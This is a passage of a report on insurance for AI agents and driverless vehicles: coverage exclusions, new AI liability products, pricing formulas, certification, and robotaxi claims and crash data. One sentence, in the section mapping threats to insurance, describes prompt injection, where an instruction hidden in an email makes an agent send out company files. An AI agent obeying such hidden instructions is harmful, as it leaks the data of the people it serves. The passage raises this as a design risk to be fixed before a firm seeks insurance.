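The last row does not fit well with the idea that poor cover will delay physical work more than office work. General liability policies normally leave road accidents to motor insurance, so ISO's forms hardly affect a driverless truck on the highway. A marketing agency whose AI agent writes advertisements is more exposed, because CG 40 48 removes the cover the agency is most likely to need. Software firms that use agents on their own code are the least affected, because liability policies never covered damage to a firm's own code.

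Cover is less certain for professional firms. Underwriters at Lloyd's considered wrong advice the most worrying of the four scenarios, and one insurer might offer a firm explicit cover while another imposes an absolute exclusion. A law firm that reads its renewal terms carefully can choose between them.

Construction probably has the most to lose. Of the 4,078 records, 3,955 (97%) were for policies that contractors commonly hold, though most other businesses hold general liability and umbrella policies too. But builders also depend on completed-work cover for years after a job, and one estimate or drawing made with AI could put a later claim in doubt. In a 2026 survey by ServiceTitan, a software company, 38% of contractors reported measurable benefits from AI, up from 17% the year before. The most common uses were cost estimating and bid management, so many contractors are running this risk.

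Public agencies and project owners often require standard general liability cover before a builder can start work, and Gallagher says many still assume it protects them broadly. Larger construction companies employ risk managers who watch for new exclusions, while smaller ones rely on their brokers. Businesses that lost silent cover for cyberattacks could usually buy a replacement, but Trades Coverage found no standalone policy from a state-licensed insurer that would replace a contractor's AI cover.

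## The new policies written for AI: what they cover, how they are priced, who can buy them

A firm whose insurance renewal contains an AI exclusion can now look for affirmative cover, which explicitly insures AI risks. Leung and colleagues found 14 such products and add-ons in public materials up to May 2026, and insurers have launched more since. Trout and colleagues describe this cover as expensive, often narrow and in short supply.

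### What the main products pay for

Since 2018, the German reinsurer Munich Re has sold aiSure, a policy that pays when an AI model performs below a level agreed in advance. Suppose a company guarantees customers that its software will catch 95% of fraudulent orders. If the software catches only 90%, the company owes those customers money, and the policy reimburses the company. The insurer only has to check the measurement, so nobody has to sue or prove negligence.

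Firms that use AI can also buy aiSure to cover their own lost revenue, according to Munich Re's *aiSure* page. Liability policies normally do not cover a firm's own losses. Mosaic, a specialist insurer, started selling a version of aiSure to AI developers and vendors in February 2026, with a limit of 15 million euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars, as Mixides reported in *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers* (2026). Dennis Bertram, Mosaic's head of AI underwriting, told The Royal Gazette that the threshold varies by risk, depending on the model and the guarantee.

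This kind of trigger suits jobs where the right answer eventually becomes clear, such as spotting fraud. It would be hard to write one for an agent that negotiates contracts, because it is unclear what a 95% success rate would mean. Most of the clients that Munich Re names sell predictions or valuations, such as earthquake warnings and prices for luxury goods, rather than agents that act alone.

Armilla sells a liability policy in the United States and Canada on behalf of underwriters at Lloyd's. *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance* lists coverage for claims over wrong outputs, defamation, leaked data, damaged property and mistakes by agents, including an agent's failure to pass a problem to a person. In one example, a retailer's chatbot quotes refund terms that the retailer doesn't offer, and the insurance pays the settlement when customers sue. Armilla raised its limit to $25 million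 per organization in January (Armilla, 2026). But the limit for each model is $5 million, so only a company that insures at least five models can use the full $25 million.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers the highest published limit, $50 million. Insurance Journal (2025) reported at AIUC's launch that the company covers AI vendors and their customers when an agent fails. Covered failures include data breaches, discriminatory hiring and incorrect automated decisions, according to VentureBeat.

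Testudo's policy pays when someone sues over harm from a company's generative AI. US companies can buy limits of up to $8.5 million, according to Insurance Insider US's *Testudo launches AI-focused GL cover backed by Lloyd’s*. Atrium, an insurer at Lloyd's, says the limit rose to $9.25 million when it and QBE joined Apollo in backing the policy. Armilla, Testudo and AIUC design policies and choose customers but rely on established insurers for most of the money, so their limits usually rise only when another insurer joins.

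Other insurers have added AI to policies they already sell. In October 2024, AXA XL introduced an add-on to its cyber policy that covers data poisoning (deliberate corruption of the data a model learns from), infringement of usage rights and violations of the EU's AI Act. It applies only to companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, so a firm whose staff only use ChatGPT is not covered. CFC, a British insurer, added explicit AI cover to seven product lines in June 2026 and similar cover to its intellectual property policy in September (McGee, *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*, 2026).

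### AIUC's certificate

AIUC insures only agents certified under its own standard, AIUC-1, which has more than 50 requirements and is unusually specific. For example, it requires filters that check answers against source material and citations that users can see, both to reduce made-up answers, and the agent must then pass outside tests. A certificate lasts 12 months, with technical tests at least every three months, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*. Schellman was the first audit firm to check companies' paperwork and controls, and the British standards body BSI now does so too, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

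The first company to buy a policy this way was ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents for customer support and sales. Its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. One of its customers, whose agent answers questions about property, earned a certificate in four weeks.

Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard doesn't define an AI agent, so the vendor decides which agent, tools and data the certificate covers. He is more concerned that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies paid the agencies that rated their debt, and this contributed to inflated ratings.

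AIUC's founders answer that they would lose money on claims if they certified bad agents. That answer is weaker if, as Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* reports, AIUC earns commission on a partner insurer's policies and doesn't carry the full risk. The partner still has money at stake, though, and could stop backing AIUC after a run of claims.

ElevenLabs says its platform powers more than three million voice agents and that employees at over 75% of Fortune 500 companies use its technology. It could hardly have grown that large in the short time since it bought the policy, so for this company insurance seems to have followed adoption. There is also some evidence that coverage can speed adoption. Patricia Thaine, the chief executive of Private AI, says in a testimonial for Armilla that Armilla's performance warranty sped up sales talks with large companies. A seller's testimonial is weak evidence,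 but the claim is modest and plausible.

### Mapping 55 threats against 26 insurance products

Leung and colleagues studied which AI losses insurers say they will pay for. They compared 55 threats, mostly from security researchers' catalogs, with 26 insurance items, which were the 14 affirmative products, six ordinary types of policy and six sets of exclusions. Three people separately coded each of the 1,430 combinations as affirmative, silent, excluded or having no public position. If they still disagreed after discussion, they chose the more cautious code.

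The threats fall into four tiers:

- Insurers openly cover some, such as hallucination (confident false output) and model drift, in which a model gets worse as the world changes.
- Some losses may fall under policies that don't mention AI. Arup's loss to the faked video call, for example, might count as ordinary fraud, with AI only as the tool.
- Insurers actively exclude others, mainly through the new wording in general liability policies.
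- A few lie outside what private insurers normally cover at all.

Leung and colleagues put three problems in the last tier. The first is an agent that can read private data, take in untrusted material and send messages outside the company. It is easy to hijack, because a stranger can hide an instruction in an email that makes the agent send out the company's files. They think firms should fix this in the design before asking for insurance. The second, companies lying to investors about their use of AI, is an old problem, since insurers don't cover deliberate wrongdoing. The third is the failure of one model that many firms rely on, and it is the only new problem of the three.

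They conclude that insurers are sorting AI losses by type rather than simply entering or leaving the market. Munich Re focuses on model performance, Armilla on hallucination and liability, and the cyber insurer Coalition on deepfakes.

The mapping is based on insurers' public statements, not their contracts. Coders marked a threat as covered if a product page named it, and Leung and colleagues call their count of covered threats an upper bound. Many of the 55 threats also overlap. The map can therefore help a firm find an insurer to ask, but it can't be used to determine whether a claim would succeed.

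Trout and colleagues recommend that policies exclude losses that start in the underlying model, such as hallucinations and outages, because one fault could hit many policyholders. For a law firm whose agent invents a court case, this exclusion might remove the cover it wanted most. To apply the exclusion, the insurer would have to show that the model caused the error rather than the firm's own setup, perhaps by rerunning the request on the model alone. Showing this is often impossible without good logs.

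The other is the rule for deciding when several losses count as one. Suppose a chatbot makes the same false promise to 1,000 customers, each of whom loses $500, and the policy has a $10,000 deductible per claim. If the insurer treats the losses as separate claims, each is below the deductible and it pays nothing. If it treats them as a single loss of $500,000, it pays $490,000. Insurers and policyholders have fought in court over similar wording for years, including over whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two.

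### Pricing without a loss history

Insurers usually set premiums from past claims, but there are few AI claims and they soon go out of date. Trout and colleagues say the length of task that agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. Two agents built on the same model can also fail at very different rates, depending on their instructions and safeguards. They propose this schematic formula:

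premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system features × sector × correlated-loss loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

- Severity is the cost of an incident. Insurers can borrow figures from human mistakes, because a data breach costs about the same whoever caused it. Red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack the system, gives an idea of the worst it could do.
- Probability is the chance of an incident each time someone uses the agent. Testers can estimate it by running the agent on realistic tasks and counting the failures.
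- Exposure is how much the firm uses the agent. Insurers often judge this by revenue, but the number of requests sent to the model would be a better measure.
- System features raise or lower the price according to how the agent works, such as whether it acts or only recommends, and whether it has good safeguards. Nuclear insurers vary premiums by up to about 40% after engineers' inspections, and cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for good security.
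- Sector reflects where the agent works. A mistake in financial services can lead to regulatory action and market losses, so the same agent should cost more to insure there than in retail stock control.
- The correlated-loss loading is a charge for shared faults. It is the most uncertain term.
- The profit margin is the share of the premium that the insurer expects to keep.

To see how the sector factor works, suppose a retailer and a financial adviser use the same customer-service agent for 100,000 conversations a year (all figures are invented). Tests suggest that one conversation in 50,000 leads to a claim, and the average claim costs $5,000, so the basic expected loss is $10,000 a year from two claims. Both firms have good safeguards, so the insurer multiplies that figure by 0.8. The correlated-loss loading is 1.25 and the profit margin is 10% for both. The only difference is the sector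 factor, which is 1 for retail and 2.5 for financial advice.

| | Retailer | Financial adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Basic expected loss | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| After system features (× 0.8) | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| After sector (× 1 or × 2.5) | $8,000 | $20,000 |
| After correlated-loss loading (× 1.25) | $10,000 | $25,000 |
| Premium (÷ 0.9) | $11,111 | $27,778 |

If the agent saves each firm $25,000 a year, the retailer gains almost $14,000 after paying the premium, while the adviser loses about $2,800. A bank that gave the same advice and bore its own losses would gain $5,000, because its expected loss is $20,000. So the premium could keep a small adviser from using an agent that a bank would adopt.

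But the factor of 2.5 is a judgment. Any factor below 2.25 would make the agent worthwhile for the adviser, and with so few claims an underwriter would struggle to justify 2.5 over 2. If the severity figure already comes from mistakes in financial advice, the sector factor would also count much of the same risk twice.

The formula also leaves out the insurer's expenses. If these made up another 25% of the premium, the retailer would pay about $15,400 and the adviser about $38,500.

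### How much the tests can tell an insurer

Tests are a poor way to measure rare failures. ElevenLabs doesn't say how many of the 5,835 tests its agents passed. If an agent passed them all, and the tests were independent and resembled normal use, an insurer could be 95% confident that the failure rate was below about 1 in 1,900. At 100,000 conversations a year, that still allows up to about 51 failures. At $5,000 each, the expected loss could be as high as $257,000, compared with the $10,000 assumed in the example. An insurer would need about 150,000 tests without a failure to be equally confident that the rate was below 1 in 50,000.

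AIUC's tests are harder than normal use because they include deliberate attacks, so an agent that does well on them may fail much less often with real customers. The insurer would still need to know how much less often. Klaimee, a start-up, says on the website of its backer, Y Combinator, that it sets prices using a scan of public data, 30 questions about how the firm manages its AI and more than 100 behavioral probes. An agent that passed 100 probes could still have a failure rate of 3%. These methods can probably identify badly run agents, but insurers still have to set most of the price by judgment.

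### Pricing from an agent's own records

Xu and colleagues would insure one customer's task at a time and set the price from a log of what the agent did. They would use fixed rules, rather than another AI model, to turn the log into an expected loss.

Their software first sorts each action into a type, such as reading, writing or deleting. It then scores the action on whether anyone can reverse it, how much it could affect, how uncertain the agent was, how late in the task it came and how clearly the agent caused it. The score for irreversibility multiplies the rest, so an action that only reads data adds no risk. Finally, it combines the scores with the value of the customer's assets and the terms of the policy. The premium is:

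premium = (1 + θ) × expected payout + λ × average payout in the worst 5% of cases

Here θ and λ are the insurer's charges for ordinary and extreme losses. Suppose an agent moving a company's customer records to a new database has a 2% chance of destroying $100,000 worth of data. The policy has a $10,000 deductible and a $50,000 limit, so it would pay $50,000, and the expected payout is $1,000. Two in five of the worst 5% of cases lead to a claim, so the average payout in those cases is $20,000. If θ is 0.3 and λ is 0.05, the premium is 1.3 × $1,000 + 0.05 × $20,000 = $2,300.

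The same figures show when a person should check the agent's work. A review that halves the risk saves $500 in expected payouts, so it is worth doing if it costs $300 but not if it costs $600.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated set of 25,000 tasks. When every customer of a product paid the same price, the average error was $17,700 per task. Pricing from the logs reduced the error to $569. The flat price overcharged customers with little at stake by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while financial firms paid up to $55,000 too little. In a separate test on 1,000 real logs from coding agents, using the scores to decide when to intervene reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%.

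These results are less impressive than they look because the losses are estimates from the researchers' own rules, not insurance claims. A pricing method that uses the same information as those rules should come close to their estimates. Experts accepted 295 of 300 loss estimates unchanged, which suggests that the rules are reasonable but doesn't show that real losses would match. The risk score was only moderately good at identifying dangerous logs. On 5,000 coding logs, it scored 0.637 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while a less transparent machine-learning model scored 0.676.

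Xu and colleagues argue that a general-purpose agent is not insurable by itself, because its tasks vary too much for past logs to predict future losses. They argue that an agent with a fixed job and limited permissions, by contrast, builds up comparable records. If they are right, agents that process invoices should be easier to insure than assistants with access to everything, whatever sector they work in.

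Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, wants to sell something similar. It plans to monitor all of a company's agents, block dangerous actions and cover the remaining risk with its own money, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). It has just raised $10 million, so it will probably need a larger insurer's backing to offer high limits.

### Who can buy cover now

CSIS warned in 2026 that most of the new market doesn't cover users of other companies' models, a group that includes most small American businesses. A company that built its own model is easier to insure because the underwriter can check its training data and tests, which a dentist who uses ChatGPT can't provide.

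That warning is now partly out of date. Armilla accepts firms that bought their AI as well as those that built it. HSB, the old steam boiler insurer now owned by Munich Re, sells AI liability insurance to small and medium-sized businesses. The policy covers injury, property damage and advertising claims that some general liability policies now exclude, according to Reinsurance News' *Munich Re’s HSB launches AI Liability Insurance for small businesses*.

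In November 2026 the insurer Cowbell announced a separate policy for smaller US businesses whose AI agents act on their behalf (*Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs*, Insurance Journal, 2026). It is meant for losses that standard cyber and general liability policies don't cover (Rosanes, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*, 2026). The policy is less than a month old, so it is too early to tell how many firms will buy it or what insurers will pay.

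| Firm or use | Cover on sale in late 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor selling an AI agent | AIUC, Armilla | No published limit above $50 million |
| Vendor guaranteeing a model's accuracy | aiSure, including through Mosaic | Works only if both sides can measure performance |
| Mid-sized or large firm using generative AI | Testudo, Armilla | Limits of $9.25 million and $25 million |
| Small firm using another company's model | HSB, Cowbell | Little or no claims record |
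| Firm whose agent damages its own business | aiSure, some cyber policies | Armilla's list covers only claims by outsiders and regulators |
| Hospital using an unsupervised clinical agent | Malpractice cover, if it doesn't exclude AI | Armilla doesn't list health care among its sectors |
| Any firm hit by a fault in a shared model | Depends on the wording | Insurers have good reason to exclude it |

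The shortage of coverage is clearest for very large deployers, though they are also the firms most able to bear their own losses. Trout and colleagues think the biggest deployments will need limits ten to a hundred times higher than those on sale, roughly $500 million to $5 billion. They believe limits in the billions are possible by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards.

Armilla lists financial services, insurance, hiring, telecommunications, retail, professional services and software, but not health care, transport, construction or manufacturing. Most of the new policies cover financial and legal harm rather than injuries. HSB's is the main exception, though self-driving vehicles have motor insurance. This fits the view that physical work will adopt AI later because it lacks insurance, but it also fits the view that insurance follows adoption, since insurers naturally start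 with the customers who already use the most AI, and those are mostly in offices.

### Government attempts to widen supply

China's guidelines of March 2026 are the most ambitious attempt so far. They call for risk reserves, which will be tried first in the area around Beijing, the Yangtze River Delta and the Greater Bay Area in the south. The People's Insurance Company of China, a state-controlled insurer, has already tried out a policy that covers claims that AI-generated content infringed someone's intellectual property, used their likeness or damaged their reputation.

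There is no good evidence yet that the guidelines have increased the use of AI. Technology insurance was already growing fast in 2025, before the guidelines came out. It also covers much more than AI, since the government's priorities include computer chips, hydrogen and nuclear fusion. A better test would compare firms in the three trial regions with similar firms elsewhere.

Connecticut is trying to give insurers better information about AI systems. Public Act 26-100, signed in June 2026, lets the state license up to five independent organizations to verify them. The state sets the goals, such as preventing particular harms, and the verifiers write the technical tests. Companies can choose whether to take part. If someone sues over a verified system, the company can use the verification as evidence, which should make the system cheaper to insure. The pilot doesn't start until July 1, 2027,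 so it can't have affected adoption yet.

Ohio's proposal would go further. Courts would presume that the owner of a verified system wasn't liable for the type of harm the verifier checked for, unless there was clear evidence of misconduct or concealment. The bill was still in committee in August. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, objects that developers who choose and pay their own verifiers will look for lenient ones. CSIS replies that the state would license the verifiers and bar their staff from owning shares in the companies they check. Those rules would help, but a verifier would still depend on its customers for income.

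Some proposals would have the government pay for the worst losses. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a backstop in stages, similar to the Price-Anderson scheme for nuclear accidents. Trout and colleagues sketch an AI version in which private insurers would cover roughly the first $500 million, an industry fund would pay the next tens of billions, and the government would cover losses beyond that. They prefer this to the federal terrorism scheme, which they think works as a subsidy and encourages insurers to take more risk.

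Congress hasn't passed an AI backstop, and designing one would be difficult. The law would have to define which failures it covered, or insurers and the government could spend years arguing over them. After the NotPetya cyberattack, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought over about $1.4 billion until they settled in 2024. CSIS also admits that Congress couldn't set sensible amounts without better data on losses, and recommends creating a national database of AI incidents first.

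A backstop would mostly help with the extreme losses that insurers exclude today. It would do less for a clinic or builder that can't find an ordinary $5 million policy, unless insurers are refusing to sell one because they fear that one fault could affect many customers at once. The private layer would also need to grow a lot, since $500 million is ten times the highest limit AIUC offers any one customer.

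## Driverless vehicles: where insurers have priced an autonomous system

Insurers know more about driverless vehicles than about any other kind of autonomous AI. Robotaxis have carried the public without a driver since 2020, researchers have compared their crashes and claims with those of human drivers, and several insurers now price coverage for miles driven by software. If a lack of insurance holds back autonomous AI, the effect should be visible here, because most countries don't allow a vehicle on a public road unless someone can pay for the damage it causes.

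### Who pays after a crash

Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the car steers and brakes, but a person has to watch the road and be ready to take over. At Level 4, the car does all the driving under certain conditions, such as within a mapped part of a city, and nobody has to supervise it.

Despite its name, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a Level 2 system when a driver supervises it. The driver remains responsible, so her motor insurer normally pays after a crash, as if she had been steering. The victim can also sue the carmaker. In August 2025 a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a 2019 crash in which a driver using Autopilot, an older Tesla system, killed a young woman. The jury put two-thirds of the blame on the driver.

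Liability is simpler for a robotaxi fleet. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, wrote the software and runs the service, so it can't pass the blame to a driver. It may share some losses with companies that supply or maintain its cars, but an injured passenger or pedestrian can easily tell which company to sue.

A driverless truck involves more companies. The carrier that hauls the freight must have liability cover, and federal law sets a minimum of $750,000 for most trucks that cross state lines. If faulty software causes a crash, the carrier or its insurer could try to recover the money from the developer, but a contract between the carrier and the developer may limit what the developer owes.

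Private owners of self-driving cars are in the most awkward position. In November 2026 Tesla invited selected customers to buy the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel, for $29,990 plus a compulsory $299 monthly subscription. Owners have to arrange their own insurance although Tesla's software does all the driving, and it isn't clear how they and Tesla would divide liability for a crash (Muller, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab*).

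This arrangement makes deductibles less effective against moral hazard. A Cybercab owner can keep the sensors clean but can't drive more carefully, so her deductible does little to prevent crashes. Only Tesla can improve the software, and it will bear the cost of crashes only if victims or insurers can recover money from it. In a robotaxi fleet, by contrast, the company that controls the software also pays for most of the software's mistakes.

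### How much cover the law requires

Thirty-eight US states have rules on the liability cover that self-driving vehicles need, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026). The required minimum ranges from Arkansas's $750,000 to California's $5 million. California's minimum is about 83 times the $60,000 of injury cover per crash that an ordinary driver there must carry. The 2017 Texas law that opened the state's roads to driverless vehicles required only as much cover as other vehicles need.

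Neither state requires an insurance policy. California also accepts a surety bond or proof of self-insurance, and Texas accepts self-insurance. Alphabet made about $100 billion in profit in 2024, which is more than $5 million every half hour. A start-up with $20 million in the bank would find it much harder to set aside a quarter of its money, and would probably need an insurer.

Britain requires more cover and makes it easier for victims to claim. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the vehicle's insurer has to compensate people hurt by a car that was driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer or anyone else at fault. If the owner altered the software or failed to install an update they should have known was critical to safety, the insurer can refuse to cover the owner's own injuries or reclaim from the owner what it paid to others.

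The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a requirement that each self-driving vehicle have an authorized company that is responsible for how it drives and can show that it is financially sound. The usual motor insurance rules apply, with no special minimum for self-driving vehicles, so cover must be unlimited for injuries and at least £1.2 million for property damage. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027 and to allow trial passenger services before then.

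Germany reaches a similar result by making the vehicle's owner strictly liable. In Trüstedt's *Liability and Safety*, an executive at the insurer Allianz explains that a victim only has to show that the vehicle's operation caused the damage, and the owner's insurer then pays and, if necessary, pursues the manufacturer. German lawmakers kept this system when they legalized autonomous vehicles but doubled the cap on strict liability for injuries to 10 million euros.

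Trüstedt argues that any other system would protect victims less well. Allianz sells motor insurance to vehicle owners, so it would lose business if liability moved to manufacturers. Still, the argument is a good one, because victims would otherwise have to work out which line of code or sensor failed. The German and British rules also help insurers, who know in advance which policy pays. In most American states, the victim of a driverless car has to prove that a company was negligent or its product was defective, which is slower and makes claim costs harder to predict.

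### What Waymo's insurance claims show

The best evidence for an insurer comes from a study by Waymo and Swiss Re, a large reinsurer. It covers 25.3 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The researchers compared liability claims against Waymo, a rough measure of the crashes it caused, with a baseline for human drivers that Swiss Re built from more than 500,000 claims over 200 billion miles.

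| Type of claim | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 78 | 88% |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 26 | 92% |

Human drivers might do better in newer cars, so Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* (2024) also compares Waymo with human-driven cars from 2018 to 2021 that had features such as automatic emergency braking. The reductions barely changed, at 86% and 90%.

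The claim counts are small, but the gap is too wide to be luck. Allowing for chance in Waymo's own counts, the results are consistent with a true reduction of 78% to 95% in property claims and 72% to 99% in injury claims. An insurer could be confident that Waymo's cars cause far fewer claims than human drivers do and still be unsure whether to expect two injury claims or seven over the next 25 million miles.

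Both injury claims were still open when Waymo published the results, so their cost is less certain than their number. If each eventually cost 13 times as much as an ordinary injury claim, the two would cost as much as the 26 that human drivers would have caused.

Both companies had a stake in the result. Waymo wants regulators and passengers to trust its cars, and Swiss Re, which has worked with Waymo since 2022, hopes to sell cover for autonomous vehicles. But claims are harder to manipulate than most safety statistics, because injured people and other drivers' insurers decide whether to make them. An earlier study by the two companies, covering 3.8 million miles, had a similar result, with no injury claims. Waymo has since published crash figures over much longer distances, but insurers can't tell from a crash count how much they will have to pay.

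### The crash rates measured by IIHS

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, reached a similar conclusion without Waymo as a partner. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports that the cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same four cities, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

Crash reports for driverless cars and human drivers are hard to compare. Companies have to report almost every bump to the federal government, and until 2025 a car that scraped its underside on the way into a parking lot counted as a crash. Human drivers report only about half of their crashes to the police. IIHS researchers took the federal reports for 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and incidents that weren't really crashes, and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of the remaining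 736.

Waymo had 89 of those crashes, 64 of them with no human supervising. Human drivers would have had roughly 200 over the same distance, about 50 million miles. Allowing for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 59% to 75%. The researchers' judgment about which crashes to include adds more uncertainty, although they would have to have wrongly excluded a great many to account for a gap this large.

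IIHS's 68% is lower than Swiss Re's 88% and 92% largely because IIHS counts crashes and Swiss Re counts liability claims. If an inattentive driver runs into the back of a Waymo car at a red light, IIHS counts the crash, but the claim goes to that driver's insurer. Liability insurers should therefore care more about Swiss Re's figures, but an insurer that also pays to repair the robotaxi and its expensive sensors needs to know about all the crashes.

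Waymo's crash rate also varied between cities. It was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix and 71% below in Los Angeles, but only 35% below in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though Waymo had driven few miles there. An insurer that gave Waymo a 68% discount in every city would charge 32% of the human price in San Francisco, where the crash rate was 65% of the human rate. If premiums followed crash rates exactly, it would collect about half of what it needed there.

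The study's biggest limitation is that it provides almost no evidence about other companies. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, had 50 crashes that a person would probably have reported, and Zoox, which belongs to Amazon, had ten. Only those companies know how many miles they drove, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. Waymo is the only major operator that publishes its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*. An insurer asked to cover a Tesla Cybercab can't rely on Waymo's figures because Tesla uses different sensors and software.

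### Half price for supervised self-driving

In January 2026 the American insurer Lemonade began charging Tesla owners about 50% less for each mile driven with Full Self-Driving (FSD) engaged. Lemonade (2026) announced the product for Arizona, with Oregon to follow a month later. By November Lemonade was selling it in six states, according to its investor updates.

Lemonade connects to the car's computer, with the owner's permission, and counts the miles that FSD and the human each drive. Its prices can also depend on the software version and the car's sensors. A Tesla owner who uses FSD for half of her miles would save about a quarter of the mileage charge. Lemonade has promised to cut prices further as the software gets safer.

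The discount applies to a person and a machine working together. Shai Wininger, Lemonade's president, said that it reflected the improvement in "you as a driver using this technology," not the technology driving by itself, according to Fintool, a financial research site. So Lemonade hasn't yet priced an autonomous system in the strict sense, because a human is supposed to be watching the car.

It is also too early to tell whether Lemonade has priced FSD miles correctly. The highlights of its third-quarter results don't separate those miles from its other business. *Lemonade posts premium growth but still losing money* (Cueto, 2026) reports that the share of premiums spent on claims was rising across the company, and *Insurtech Lemonade Posts $43.7M Loss for Q3* (Hemenway, 2026) reports the quarter's loss of $43.7 million. These company-wide results also include home, pet and renters insurance,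 so they aren't evidence that FSD miles are unprofitable.

A fast-growing insurer may accept thin margins to win customers. EMARKETER's *Lemonade's Tesla discount tests a new model for auto insurance* describes the discount as partly a way to attract affluent owners of electric cars. Lemonade's car business is also small. It had about $187 million of annual premiums in February, according to Insurance Journal's *Lemonade Books Q4 Net Loss of $21.7M as Customer Count Grows* (2026), out of more than $300 billion that Americans pay for car insurance. If the discount were a mistake, it would hurt Lemonade, but larger insurers would not learn much from it.

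Access to data probably matters as much as willingness to take on risk. Lemonade can offer the discount only because Tesla lets it see which miles FSD drove. An insurer without that data has to charge for every mile as if a person drove it.

### Cover for Cybercabs, European robotaxis and trucks

Roamly, a specialist insurance business based in Austin, announced a policy for Cybercab owners on November 18, 2026 (Scott, 2026, *Roamly Targets Tesla*). Like Lemonade, it takes data directly from the car. Aaron Ammar, its chief insurance officer, said that owners shouldn't have to "wait for the insurance market to catch up with the car." Tesla planned to deliver the first cars in December, so Roamly was willing to offer cover before any owner had a Cybercab and without a claims record. It isn't clear what the policy costs, what its limits are or who would pay for a very large claim.

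Waymo has chosen a much larger insurer for its move into Europe. In September 2026 it agreed with Allianz Partners, part of the Allianz group, to develop fleet insurance, general and product liability cover, and claims handling for its robotaxis, starting in Germany. *Waymo partners with Allianz on insurance ahead of European robotaxi rollout* (Browning, 2026) describes the terms, and the German broadcaster n-tv also reported the deal in *Waymo plant Robotaxi-Start in München und Berlin* (2026). Allianz already works in this field and insures test sites in Germany, Norway and Singapore.

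The two companies also plan to study crashes together and may publish the results once the service has run for a while. This would partly solve a problem that Waymo (2022) raised when it first partnered with Swiss Re. If autonomous cars have fewer accidents, insurers will have less claims data for their usual models and will have to rely more on crash analysis and simulated driving.

Driverless trucks have less of a record than robotaxis. Aurora, an American developer, began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in the spring of 2025. The public evidence on claims is nearly all about cars. The Swiss Re and IIHS results come from city taxis, and a truck weighing up to 40 tons does more damage in a crash, so those results are a poor guide to what a truck insurer should charge for highway miles.

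### Missing data and very large jury awards

Not all insurers think they are ready to do what Lemonade has done. The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC) responded to IIHS's findings by saying that insurers shouldn't rate automated miles differently from human ones until they have credible data on how often automated vehicles crash, what the claims cost, what caused them and how much repairs cost (Washington, 2026, *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*).

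NAMIC's members insure millions of human drivers, so they have little to gain from hurrying, but the data gap is real. Waymo has shown how often its cars crash, and the claims study shows how often people claim against it. There is little public evidence of what those claims cost, and other companies don't even disclose their mileage. But if insurers waited and all charged automated miles at the human rate, the safest systems would subsidize the rest.

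Underwriters also worry that American juries will return nuclear verdicts, the industry's term for awards of more than $10 million. A leading underwriter told Insurance Business in *Autonomous vehicle insurers fear nuclear verdicts despite safer roads* (2026) that fewer injuries may not reduce robotaxi operators' liability losses in the United States.

A rough calculation shows how much a few awards could matter. If an ordinary injury claim costs $30,000, close to the American average, human drivers' 26 claims over 25.3 million miles would cost $780,000 and Waymo's two would cost $60,000, a saving of $720,000. A single $10 million award would cancel the savings from about 350 million miles.

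Human drivers would be involved in around four deaths over that distance at the usual American rate. If deaths fell as much as injury crashes did in the IIHS study, a robotaxi fleet would be involved in just under one. A $10 million award for each death would then use up most of the saving on injury claims, despite the much lower death rate.

When a human driver kills someone, the driver's insurer rarely faces a large jury verdict. Many drivers carry $100,000 of cover or less and have few other assets, so the victim's lawyer settles for the policy limit. A robotaxi company can pay a large verdict in full. Its lawyers also have to defend an engineering decision that applies to every car in the fleet, which may look worse to a jury than one person's moment of inattention.

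Trucking companies already face this problem. In 2018 a Texas jury awarded about $90 million against Werner, an American carrier, after a pickup lost control on an icy highway, crossed the median and collided with its truck. The Texas Supreme Court did not throw out the award until 2025, so an insurer could have kept a large sum in reserve for seven years.

Even a string of large awards against robotaxis would probably cost insurers less than human drivers' crashes across a whole country, because there are so few robotaxis. Waymo can also cap its insurer's losses by buying a policy with a fixed limit and paying the rest itself. Insurers' fear of large awards is mostly American. In Britain, judges set compensation for injuries and punitive damages are rare, and German courts don't award them.

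Jury awards make cover expensive, and faults shared across a fleet could make it hard to get. Allianz's *Autonomous mobility in the US, China, and Europe* mentions a software update that reportedly caused a widespread robotaxi outage in Wuhan, China. An outage costs the fleet's owner fares and annoys other drivers, but an update that made the cars misjudge pedestrians could cause many crashes before anyone stopped the fleet. Once an operator notices a fault, though, it can pull its cars off the road within minutes, so a shared fault is easier to contain here than in software that thousands of separate companies run.

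### Did any launch wait for insurance?

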